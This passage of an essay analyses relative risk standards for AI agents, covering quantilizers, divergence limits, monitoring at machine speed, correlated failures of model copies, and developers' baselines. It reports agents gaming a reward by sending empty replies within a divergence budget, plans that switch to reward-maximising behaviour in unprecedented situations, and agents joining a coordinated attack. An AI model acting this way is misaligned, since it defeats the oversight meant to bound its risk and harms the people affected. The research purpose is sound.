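Cohen and colleagues describe the same growth on a logarithmic scale. Developers commonly train language models to earn rewards while limiting their Kullback–Leibler divergence from a base model. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probability of doing what it does and the base model's probability of doing the same. The divergence over an agent's lifetime is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 can add about 6.6 bits per decision, because 2^6.6 is about 100. Five decisions can add about 33 bits, which matches the factor of ten billion.

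Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm through their pattern. In another of Taylor's examples, an agent buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution is a fair coin toss. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, then runs the record as a program after a million trades. The agent could write a dangerous program by choosing when to buy and when to sell. Each trade would be at most twice as likely as under the coin toss, but the chance of coin tosses producing the same program is one in 2^1,000,000, a number with about 300,000 digits.

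An agent that picked each trade separately for that minute's profit would have no reason to write the program, and Taylor suspected that choosing actions separately is usually safe. An agent that ranks each action by how well it serves a long plan is dangerous because it can carry out the plan while staying within its multiple at every step.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) shows that when an agent repeatedly attempts a dangerous task with several stages, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure, the growth of the risk depends on how much progress each failure erases. Suppose a task has four stages and the agent has a 1% chance of passing each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, one attempt has a one in 100 million chance of success, and 1,000 attempts give it a chance of about one in 100,000. If the agent instead keeps its progress, 1,000 attempts give it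 a chance of about 99%, because it would pass about ten stages on average in that many attempts and needs to pass only four. Later attempts are then far riskier than the first, so a developer who tested only fresh attempts would badly underestimate the total risk.

### Choosing a whole year's plan at once

Taylor's joint choice works for any number of decisions. The agent ranks complete plans for the year, each of which specifies what to do in every situation that might arise, and picks at random from the best 1% of the base distribution. No plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the one-decision proof covers the whole year, including every pattern of actions within it. Carey defined the problem this way for the three game experiments, where an "action" was a policy for playing an entire game and the stated and hidden rewards both covered the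 whole run.

Choosing a whole year of behaviour at once requires a base distribution of whole years of human behaviour. If the distribution describes a single clerk's year, the agent's yearly risk is at most 100 times 1 in 100,000, or 0.1%, but the agent can do no more than a clerk's work. For an agent that makes ten million decisions, the comparison must be a year in which people make ten million decisions, with a risk of about 1%. A hundred times that is about 100%, so the limit rules nothing out. Choosing the whole year at once prevents the multiple from compounding across decisions, but the human risk being multiplied still grows with the number of decisions.

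A developer would also struggle to get such a distribution. No one has made ten million screening decisions in a year, and 1,000 clerks working separately don't behave like one agent that can coordinate all its choices. A hundred years of records would contain only one example from the best 1%.

The agent would also lose most of its advantage. Suppose a clerk clears 100 orders on an average Friday, with a standard deviation of 40, and the Fridays are independent. In the earlier example, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 cleared 250 by choosing separately each Friday. Over a year of 50 Fridays, the clerk's good and bad days largely cancel out, so the best 1% of years average about 115 orders per Friday.

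A compromise is possible if harm depends only on the agent's situation, such as whether someone has switched off the screening software, and not on how it came about. The developer can then limit the share of time the agent spends in each situation to a fixed multiple of the share under human control. When there are few enough situations to list, a computer can find the best policy within this limit fairly quickly. In the share-trading example, though, the situation would have to include the entire record of trades, and there are too many possible records for any computer to list.

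Even a limit on an agent's total divergence over its lifetime may fail if the base distribution is a learned model of human behaviour. Cohen and colleagues proved, for an idealized learner, that however long an agent operates, it needs only a limited amount of divergence from such a model to earn nearly the maximum reward. The agent can behave like the model until something unprecedented happens and then switch to the plan that earns the most. The model is uncertain what people would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it assigns this plan a small probability, which the agent can then increase. A lifetime limit of 20 bits would let an agent raise the probability of one event from one in a million under the model to certainty.

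More training data helps very little, because simple but unprecedented events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues cite self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets. An agent that makes ten million decisions a year will have many more chances to encounter such events than a clerk. The theorem concerns an ideal learner, and today's systems are too weak to show the failure exactly, although Cohen and colleagues found a milder version when they trained a real language model.

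### Converting a yearly limit into a limit per decision

A regulator who starts from an absolute standard can run the calculation in reverse. Let *T* be the limit on the risk per year. If the harms of separate decisions add up, *N* decisions with a risk of *k* × *h* each stay within the limit when

*k* ≤ *T* / (*h* × *N*).

With a limit of one in a million per year, the agent's multiple in the example may be at most 10^−6 / (10^−9 × 10^7), or 1/10,000. The agent would have to be 10,000 times as safe as the clerk on each decision, but its developer promised only that it would be no more than 100 times as dangerous. The table repeats the calculation for other limits and gives the number of decisions an agent could make if its multiple were fixed. The last row uses Russell's looser limit for extinction.

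| Yearly limit | Highest multiple at 10 million decisions | Decisions per year at a multiple of 100 | Decisions per year at a multiple of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1/10 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1/1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1/10,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1/1,000,000 | 1 every ten years | 10 |

No quantilizer can guarantee a multiple below one. Its probabilities and the clerk's both add up to 100%, so if it takes some actions less often than the clerk, it must take others more often. An agent that took every action at most 1/10,000 as often as the clerk would have to do nothing, or ask somebody else, in at least 9,999 cases out of 10,000. With ten million decisions a year, it would make about 1,000 by itself, which is the number the table allows at a multiple of one.

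An agent that only imitated the clerk, but at its own faster pace, would carry a risk of about 1% a year, which is 10,000 times the limit of one in a million. A single clerk working at normal speed also exceeds the limit, by a factor of ten. Someone who finds the clerk's work acceptable could reasonably conclude that the limit is too strict, but the agent would exceed even a limit set at the clerk's level of risk.

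The 1% also assumes perfect imitation. Cohen and colleagues cite a result by Ross and Bagnell about programs that learn from demonstrations. If such a program has a probability ε of making an error at each step in situations that people normally encounter, the expected number of errors over *n* steps can reach *n*²ε, because a single error may lead to an unfamiliar situation in which the program keeps making more. With 100 steps and an ε of one in 10,000, the expected number of errors is up to one, compared with one hundredth if the errors didn't spread. Ross and Bagnell also found a training method that reduces the figure to about *n*ε, but only where a program can usually recover from its errors, and a catastrophe in the strict sense rules out recovery.

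### Ways to meet the limit

The simplest remedy is to let the agent take fewer actions. Under a limit of one in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could make ten decisions a year, one with *q* = 0.1 could make 100, and an imitator could make 1,000. A company could also combine quantilization and imitation, making five decisions a year at *q* = 0.01 for the problems that most need an unusual solution and 500 by imitation for the rest.

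*Insuring Every Action* describes a way to enforce such a budget. Before the agent takes an action with side effects, a program calculates a charge for the action's risk and compares it with what remains in a fixed reserve. If the reserve covers the charge, the program allows the action and deducts the charge. Otherwise it substitutes a safer action, refers the matter to someone else or records that it could not proceed. The proposed reserve is capital, which can't compensate for a catastrophe, but the company could keep a reserve of probability instead. Each decision at *q* = 0.01 would then use up a tenth of the yearly limit. However, the method depends on accurate charges, and charges for single actions would miss harm that results from several actions combined.

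Some developers already limit how long an agent works. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of agents, three of the 35 participants used timeouts to stop an agent that exceeded its expected time or budget. Five had mechanisms that let an agent reflect, retry or improve its answers. Retrying can make an agent more likely to finish a complex task, but it also increases the number of actions.

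*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises the possibility of treating an agent like an apprentice, whose employer gathers evidence of good work over time instead of relying on one assessment at the start. A company could raise the cap on decisions as the agent's record improved. But at ten decisions a year, building a useful record would take a very long time.

Another remedy is a safer base distribution. To make ten million decisions a year with a multiple of 100 and keep the total risk within one in a million, the agent would need a base risk of 10^−15 per decision, a million times lower than the clerk's. Better training for the clerks is unlikely to achieve that. Removing dangerous actions from the list can help more, because an action with zero probability in the base distribution stays at zero for any *q* and any number of decisions. For example, if the ordering system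 blocks every shipment that the screening software has flagged, the agent can't release one.

This remedy works only for foreseen dangers, whereas the main attraction of the fixed multiple was that it also covers unforeseen ones. The remedy also makes the agent less useful. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, organisations usually restrict an agent's actions until it fits a traditional risk assessment, which limits it to narrow, procedural tasks.

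The company could instead refer decisions to people. If the agent hands a decision over entirely, the risk of that decision returns to the human level, and ten million such decisions still carry a risk of 1% a year. Referral reduces the risk more as a second check, where an action goes ahead only if a person approves the agent's proposal. In the worst case, the quantilizer proposes one catastrophic action a year on average. To keep the annual risk within one in a million, the reviewers could miss no more than one in a million of these, which would be hard for people who spend their days approving harmless proposals.

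It would also take 1,000 clerks to review every decision, if reviewing one takes as long as making it. A single reviewer working around the clock would have about three seconds for each. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of AI risks for auditors, concludes that meaningful oversight of each decision is impossible when an agent acts at machine speed. *The Perils of Agency* reports that developers who made users confirm or revise an agent's actions found this especially important for high-stakes operations. If the agent could identify the riskiest 0.1% of its decisions, one clerk could review all 10,000 of them in a year. The average risk of each unreviewed decision would then have to be no more than about one in ten trillion.

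A person could also approve plans instead of single decisions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests this as an alternative to approving the agent once. If each plan covered 1,000 decisions, the agent's yearly work would need 10,000 approvals, which is the number of decisions the clerk makes in a year. A reviewer who saw the whole plan could notice a dangerous pattern that no single decision would show, such as five Fridays in a row without checks. But the plan would have to be detailed enough to show the pattern, and the agent would have to follow the plan.

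## How speed, leverage and shared errors change the risk of each action

An approval that would be harmless from a clerk may be dangerous from an agent. The agent may work too fast for anyone to correct it, its action may have wider effects, or a thousand copies may make the same mistake at once. The calculations so far have assumed instead that an action is equally dangerous whoever takes it. The quantilizer proof also relies on this assumption, because it uses the same cost function *c*(*a*) for the clerk and the agent.

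Suppose an action costs up to *m* times as much when the agent takes it as when the clerk does. The cap on probabilities still holds, so the agent's expected cost is at most

*m* × (the clerk's expected cost) / *q*.

With *q* = 0.01 and *m* = 10, a promise of "at most 100 times" becomes a limit of 1,000 times.

### Errors that outrun correction

Correction time is how long people take to notice an error and stop its effects. Suppose a courier collects the DNA company's parcels at five o'clock each day. Before then, a supervisor rereads the clerk's 40 decisions and catches 90% of the bad ones. The clerk's risk of one in a billion per decision already accounts for the supervisor's checks. The agent makes about 27,400 decisions a day. If the supervisor can still reread only 40, the chance of catching any given bad approval falls from 90% to about 0.13%. A bad approval from the agent is then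 about ten times as likely to reach the courier as an identical one from the clerk. This tenfold increase is in addition to the extra risk from making more decisions.

In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software made errors much faster than its staff could correct them. The details come from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings. (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates American stock markets.)

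That July, Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the markets. A technician missed the eighth, which still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned this program on. The old program was meant to stop trading once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares and never retested the program.

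When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server kept sending orders that Knight had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. A person making the same mistake by hand, at one trade every ten seconds, would have made about 270 trades in that time.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the old program there too. If the losses built up evenly, each minute of delay cost about $10 million. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but hadn't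 connected it to anything that could stop the trading. The SEC concluded that without proper controls, speed "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

Knight's software was an ordinary program, and lost money can be replaced, but the same remedy applies to AI agents because only an automatic control can respond quickly enough. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated monitoring that can halt an agent or call in a person. Monitoring is most needed when an action is hard to undo, such as transferring money or deleting records. A monitor can prevent a catastrophe only if it stops the action in time, and a badly adjusted one can miss critical failures or overwhelm the people it alerts. Monitoring may also cost about as much as running the agent.

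### Actions that reach further

An agent's leverage depends largely on its permissions. If one order in a million is dangerous, approving a single order unread has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing a dangerous parcel. Switching off the screening rules for a day lets 27,400 orders through, with a 2.7% chance that at least one is dangerous. Both are single actions, but the second is about 27,000 times as risky.

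A quantilizer built on a clerk's behaviour will never edit the screening rules if the clerk can't. The multiple becomes misleading when an action keeps its name but gains new effects. Suppose the company connects the agent to its customer database, so that approving an order also adds the buyer to a list of trusted customers. The agent's approval looks the same as a clerk's in the records, but it also releases every later order from that buyer.

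People can have great leverage too. Knight's technician missed one server, and automated trading turned that omission into millions of trades. Companies often require a second person to check such work, but Knight had no written procedure requiring it. The fair comparison for an agent that will edit the screening rules is an employee who is allowed to edit them and whose changes get the same checks.

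Developers have even more leverage, because one change to a model can affect all its users. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields now rely on a small number of models, so a fault in one model can spread to every application that uses it.

### A thousand clerks and a thousand copies

Suppose 1,000 companies each receive the same forged licence. In one case, a clerk at each company checks it, and the clerks' errors are independent. In the other, an identical copy of one agent checks it at each company, and either all the copies accept it or none do. Each clerk and each copy has a 1% chance of being fooled.

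| | 1,000 independent clerks | 1,000 identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one error | 99.996% | 1% |
| Chance of 30 or more errors | About 1 in 5 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 1 in 10^2000 | 1% |

Each copy is as reliable as a clerk, so its risk multiple is one, but the 1,000 copies are 10^1998 times as likely as 1,000 clerks to all fail together.

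Whether this matters depends on how the harm grows with the number of failures. If every error costs $1,000 to fix, the expected cost is $10,000 in both cases. If the harm grows with the square of the number of errors, the copies' expected harm is about 90 times the clerks'. The difference is even larger if a catastrophe requires several failures together. A smuggler who has to get the same licence past five particular companies has one chance in ten billion of succeeding against the clerks, but one in 100 against the copies.

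Correlated errors make the copies safer than the clerks when a single failure is enough to cause the harm. A smuggler who tries all 1,000 companies and needs only one to be careless will almost certainly get past one of the clerks, but has only a 1% chance against the copies. This advantage shrinks if the smuggler can keep trying different forgeries, because a forgery that fools one copy will also fool the rest. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single malicious instruction or unfamiliar situation can trigger every agent built on the same model.

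The same arithmetic applies to wrongful refusals. An honest customer refused by an independent clerk can try another company, but one refused by an AI model gains nothing by applying to another copy of it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) therefore looks at the chance that all the models fail the same person, as well as each model's own error rate.

Most groups of agents fall between complete independence and perfect correlation. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for these cases. If *N* agents have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

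(1 − ρ) × σ² / *N* + ρ × σ².

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. Suppose 1,000 clerks make an average of ten errors a day in total. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of that total is about three. A correlation of 0.1 between clerks raises it to about 32, which makes a very bad day much more likely without changing the average.

### How similar the errors of different models are

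Using agents from several developers protects a company from correlated failure less than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, especially if both are accurate overall. In one set of 71 models, two with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites similar findings across developers and warns that counting developers can overstate how diverse a group of models is.

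Taking a vote among models may not solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted.

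People's errors aren't independent either, so the clerks in the table are better than real clerks would be. Clerks who learned from the same manual will share its mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which AI coding agents wrote 48 versions of one program using 23 models, and many of the versions failed together. The study repeated an experiment from the 1980s in which programs that people had written separately also failed together more often than chance would predict. Still, some evidence suggests that AI models are more alike than people are. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models with no reason to agree or disagree made much more similar choices than people did. People were also far better at choosing differently from one another when the task rewarded it.

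Agents can also influence one another directly. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents communicated with one another, and about 700 later joined the attack. A risk estimate based on one agent working alone would leave out any effect of this communication.

### A fleet of cars in a power cut

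On December 20, 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road for an answer.

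The most detailed public figures are in the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were operating in the area affected by the power cut, and they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96% of these cases, the car later drove on without anyone having to retrieve it. But a stalled car delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes, and emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline. The agency says it is hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut.

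KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported after a city hearing in March that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. Such a system can be adequate every day until a shared cause overwhelms it. In an invented example where each request takes a minute, 70 operators can answer 70 requests a minute, which is enough if each of the 3,000 cars requests help once an hour. If a shared cause makes 829 of those cars request help every five minutes, they alone send about 166 requests a minute. The queue then grows until the requests stop, however well each car drives.

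The harm probably also grew faster than the number of stalled cars. Other drivers can usually get around one stationary car, but a resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the cars were blocking one another. An operator may then have to move them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

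Waymo says that its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. That can be true even though the fleet stalled at dark traffic signals, which human drivers could deal with without waiting for answers from the same 70 people. A comparison of crashes per mile can therefore favour the cars without measuring how the whole fleet will behave in an emergency.

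### Where agents have the advantage

Identical copies are also easier to correct than people. After the power cut, Waymo sent the whole fleet an update with more information about outages. If 1,000 clerks each have to make a particular mistake before they learn to avoid it, the company suffers 1,000 mistakes, whereas a developer can correct every copy of an agent after one copy makes the mistake. This advantage over people is large for repairable harms but much smaller for catastrophes, because the correction comes only after the first one has happened. A faulty correction can also spread to every copy, much as Knight's attempted repair spread the fault to seven more servers.

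Shared behaviour can also be useful when the models have good information. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which language models traded alongside traders who acted at random. As the models' share of the trading grew, prices moved closer to the asset's true value. But when every model received the same false commentary claiming that the asset was overvalued by 25–30%, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline.

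Agents don't get tired, so they may notice things that people miss late in a shift. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that even a mediocre AI system can make a laboratory safer if it misses different hazards from the people working there. The paper contains no new experiment. It calculates the chance that both miss a hazard by multiplying their separate chances of missing it. A person who catches 80% of hazards misses 20%, and an AI system that catches 70% misses 30%, so together they miss

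0.2 × 0.3 = 6%.

A tired person who catches only half of the hazards would miss 15% with the system's help, instead of 50% alone.

Multiplying the two numbers assumes that the errors are independent. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected answers from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. The most common answer among three people was right 62.5% of the time, and an AI model's answer was right 65.3% of the time. Both were wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent.

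The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two AI models. Adding a person to an AI check therefore helped more than adding a second AI model. If the errors in Radpour's first example had a correlation of 0.41, the person and the system would together miss about 13.5% of hazards. That is more than twice Radpour's 6%, but still clearly below the 20% the person would miss alone.

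This benefit partly depends on people reaching their own judgements. On questions the model got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% of the time when they first saw several possible answers from a model. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't establish that the help caused the drop, but Radpour also warns that errors become correlated when people defer to an AI system. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, likewise found that people and language models tend to err in the same direction when forecasting. Telling the model to focus on what others might have missed reduced the overlap but didn't reliably remove it.

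The DNA company could have the clerk judge each order before seeing the agent's verdict and let either of them block it, although this would also block more orders that are harmless. The company would lose this protection if the agent replaced the clerk, which is the use that relative standards are usually meant to cover.

### What a relative standard would have to hold fixed

Human risk remains a meaningful comparison only if an action has about the same consequences when an agent takes it as when a person does. That requires limits on the agent's pace, permissions and number of copies.

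The limit on an agent's pace should depend on how long it takes to correct its mistakes. The supervisor in the earlier example rereads 40 decisions before the parcels leave. An agent making 19 decisions a minute would have to stop about every two minutes to give the supervisor the same chance to review them. It could work faster if an automatic check caught nine in ten bad approvals before dispatch, as the supervisor does.

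The agent's permissions should match those of the people in the base distribution, including any requirement for a second approval. If a customer later connects the agent to a new tool, the comparison no longer covers everything the agent can do. The developer would then need evidence of how people behave with the same tool, or would have to block the new actions.

When many copies of an agent are running, the standard should compare the whole group with a group of people facing the same situation. A regulator could limit how many companies rely on one model for the same safety check, but would still have to test whether different models fail together. Existing rules may offer little help. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that even financial regulators' tools for managing system-wide risks focus on human failures.

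A developer who can't hold these conditions fixed could instead set a lower multiple. If the agent's actions are up to ten times as harmful as a clerk's, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 keeps the total multiple within 100. But the developer would have to estimate how much more harmful the agent's actions are, including in ways nobody has foreseen, and the fixed multiple was meant to avoid that kind of estimate.

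## Which baseline a relative standard should use

The calculations so far treat the clerk's risk as a single number, but clerks differ. "No more dangerous than a human" could refer to an average clerk, a careful one, or a statistical model trained on clerks' records. AI companies often use other baselines, such as the world before AI or a rival's latest release. A multiple of 100 allows a different amount of risk with each baseline, so a developer who is free to choose the baseline can make almost any multiple easy to meet.

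### Average people and careful people

Suppose that 999 of 1,000 clerks each have a one-in-ten-billion chance of causing a catastrophe per decision. The remaining clerk approves orders without looking and has a one-in-a-million chance. The average is about 1.1 in a billion, or 11 times the risk of a typical clerk, and the one careless clerk accounts for 91% of the total risk. An agent that is allowed 100 times the average risk could be 1,100 times as dangerous as almost every clerk.

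Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. An average driver would be a weaker baseline, because the average includes people who drive drunk or half asleep. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. This second aim matters because vehicles that are as safe per mile as a careful driver could still cause more deaths if people travelled much further in them.

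For a quantilizer, the choice of people can matter more than the choice of multiple. If the reckless clerk approves everything unread every Friday and the others never do, this action has a probability of 0.1% in the combined records. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 raises that to 10%. If the company removes that clerk's records, the probability falls to zero. But the company can only remove people whose recklessness it has noticed, and a clerk who is waiting to wave through one particular order looks as careful as anyone else.

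European transport regulation compares whole systems instead of individual people. Its principle of no added risk is known by a French phrase meaning "globally at least as good", as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. For the DNA company, the existing system would include both the clerk and the supervisor who rereads decisions before the courier arrives. An agent that matched the clerk but left the supervisor unable to keep up would fail this standard.

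There is also a practical argument for comparing an AI system with the process it replaces. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) points out that the correct answers needed to measure either one's error rate are often unavailable. Outcomes may be delayed or unknowable, and records may be incomplete, especially for old processes that people regard as safe by convention. The paper proposes assessing the difference in risk without those answers. For example, the DNA company could give the same orders to the clerk and the agent and examine the cases where they disagree. This test would reveal common differences, but a one-in-ten-billion mistake would almost certainly not appear in the sample.

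### A learned model of a person

In practice, an agent's base distribution will come from a model trained on human behaviour, so the quantilizer's guarantee limits the agent's risk to a multiple of the model's risk. The model's risk may be far higher than the clerk's.

Suppose the clerk would never switch off the screening software, but the model gives this action a probability of one in a million. The model is still almost perfect by the usual measures of prediction. Yet a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could switch off the software once in 10,000 decisions, or about 1,000 times in a year of ten million decisions. That rate is within the limit of 100 times the model's probability, but it exceeds any multiple of the clerk's probability, which is zero.

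Cohen and colleagues showed in 2024 that the same gap arises when a developer limits an agent's Kullback–Leibler divergence from a model trained to predict people. Training penalizes the model heavily for giving too little probability to something people do, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to something they never do. The agent's divergence from people can therefore be infinite, even if the model predicts people very well and the agent copies it exactly.

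The gap matters most in unfamiliar situations, where a model leaves some probability for plans that people would never choose, and an agent can then raise that probability. Good learners favour simple explanations, so they leave extra probability for behaviour with a short description. Plans that earn nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions, however destructive they are, because "do whatever earns the most" is a short instruction.

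The proof makes the last step exact for an ideal learner that considers every computable model. For each model of the clerk, the learner also considers a second one that gives the same predictions until a new event, such as the first order from a particular country, and afterwards predicts the plan that earns the most reward. Until the event happens, every record of the clerk's behaviour fits both models equally well. The second model starts with less weight only because its description is longer. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, it keeps at least about a millionth of the first model's weight, however many years of records the developer collects before the event.

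Collecting more records barely helps, because the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of the elapsed time.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model that anyone can download. They trained agents to play a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral wrote the student's replies. Another program rated the mood of each reply from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Over the whole conversation, the agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 20 nats in three runs and 10 nats in four. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little.

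The agents learned to send empty replies. The student then tended to do the same, and the rating program gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. The agents with a budget of 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies and so increased their reward. Starting the pattern of empty replies used most of the budget in the first few replies. Continuing it used little, because Mixtral itself predicts more empty replies once a conversation contains several.

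With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that Mixtral would do with a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." So the agents probably diverged from human teachers by more than the 10 nats they were allowed relative to Mixtral.

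GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations and rated the original Mixtral the better teacher 84.7% of the time against agents with a divergence budget of 10 nats, and 88.7% against those with 20. Lengthening the conversation without raising the budget did not make the agents' silences rarer, and made them more frequent with 20 nats. A developer who sees only a small average divergence per word could therefore miss a complete change in behaviour.

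This experiment is weaker evidence about catastrophe than the theorem might suggest. The agents' silence was rude but not dangerous. It was also simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, so the experiment did not test the claim that the plans with the highest reward are simple. The theorem concerns a learner that no computer could run. The experiment does show that a real language model can give far too much probability to something people hardly ever do, and that training for reward can find it. Unlike the silence, which is obvious in these conversations, an overestimate of the probability of an action that people take once in a billion times would go unnoticed.

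Changing the measure of closeness doesn't solve the problem. If a developer limited the difference between the agent's and the person's probability of any event to one percentage point, the agent could still raise the probability of a catastrophe from one in a billion to about 1%. Cohen and colleagues proved that under a limit of this kind, an agent makes only the actions that earn the most reward more likely, even if the developer has a perfect model of a trusted person.

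Cohen and colleagues would instead use the cautious learner described earlier as the baseline. If the learner's leading models include the true model of the person, an agent within 10 nats of the learner is also within 10 nats of the person. They describe this as changing the principle from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Combining several models might approximate this baseline, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless a strong argument shows that the models cover every relevant possibility.

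### The world before AI and the world with rival AI

Companies that release general-purpose models often ask how much risk a new model adds, and the answer depends on the baseline they compare it with. Williams and colleagues list several baselines, including human performance on a task, the models available in 2023, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide them into "pre-AI" baselines, which leave out modern AI systems, and "post-AI" baselines, which include the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers don't consistently specify which kind they use.

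Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe from some cause was 1% before AI, and a regulator lets each new model raise that risk by up to a tenth of its level just before the model's release.

| Release | Yearly risk afterwards | Increase since the last release | Increase since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.21% | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 1.33% | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 1.46% | 10% | 46% |
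| 5 | 1.61% | 10% | 61% |

All five releases pass, although a single release with the same total effect would have failed. With a pre-AI baseline, the second release would have failed. The five models could come from five companies, none of which raised the risk by more than a tenth. A developer can also split an improvement that would fail into several smaller releases that pass. If the starting risk were low enough to keep growing at this rate, the 49th release would take the total past 100 times its original level.

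The European transport principle doesn't allow this drift, because its multiple is one. If each new railway is at least as safe as the last, the risk after five replacements is no higher than at the start. A moving baseline is dangerous only if the multiple is above one or if assessors mistake a more dangerous system for an equally safe one.

Alaga and Chen warn that under post-AI baselines, each model may look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

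#### Why companies look at their competitors

By October 2025, 13 AI developers had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six considered competitors' models in some way. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 let the company relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to conclude that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's framework of May 2025 had a similar clause, under which the company would also press the US government to regulate. The original 2023 version had allowed Anthropic to loosen its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency".

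Google DeepMind's framework allowed weaker security for a model if it was no more capable than public models that also had weaker security. Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with what was already available, though Amazon's wording didn't clearly include rival models. Meta's threshold for critical risk applied only if a threat "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, that test could exempt two equally dangerous models, because removing just one of them would not prevent the threat.

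The main reason for such clauses, which Williams and colleagues find intuitively reasonable, is that a safeguard achieves little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Safeguards also take time and money, and a company that keeps them may lose customers to less careful rivals. Similar reasoning occasionally appears in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus may add little risk if many already do. But those laboratories work under strict regulation, and an aviation regulator would be very unlikely to relax an airline's safety rules because a competitor had more passenger deaths.

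Whether the total risk stays the same depends on how people use the models. Suppose ten attackers a year look for help with a biological weapon. A rival's model helps anyone who asks, while the company's safeguards stop 99% of attempts. If all ten attackers know about the rival's model and can switch to it easily, they all get help whether or not the company relaxes its safeguards. But if three of them know only the company's better-known model, relaxing the safeguards raises the expected number who get help from about seven to ten. Attackers might also combine two models with different strengths and achieve more than they could with either alone.

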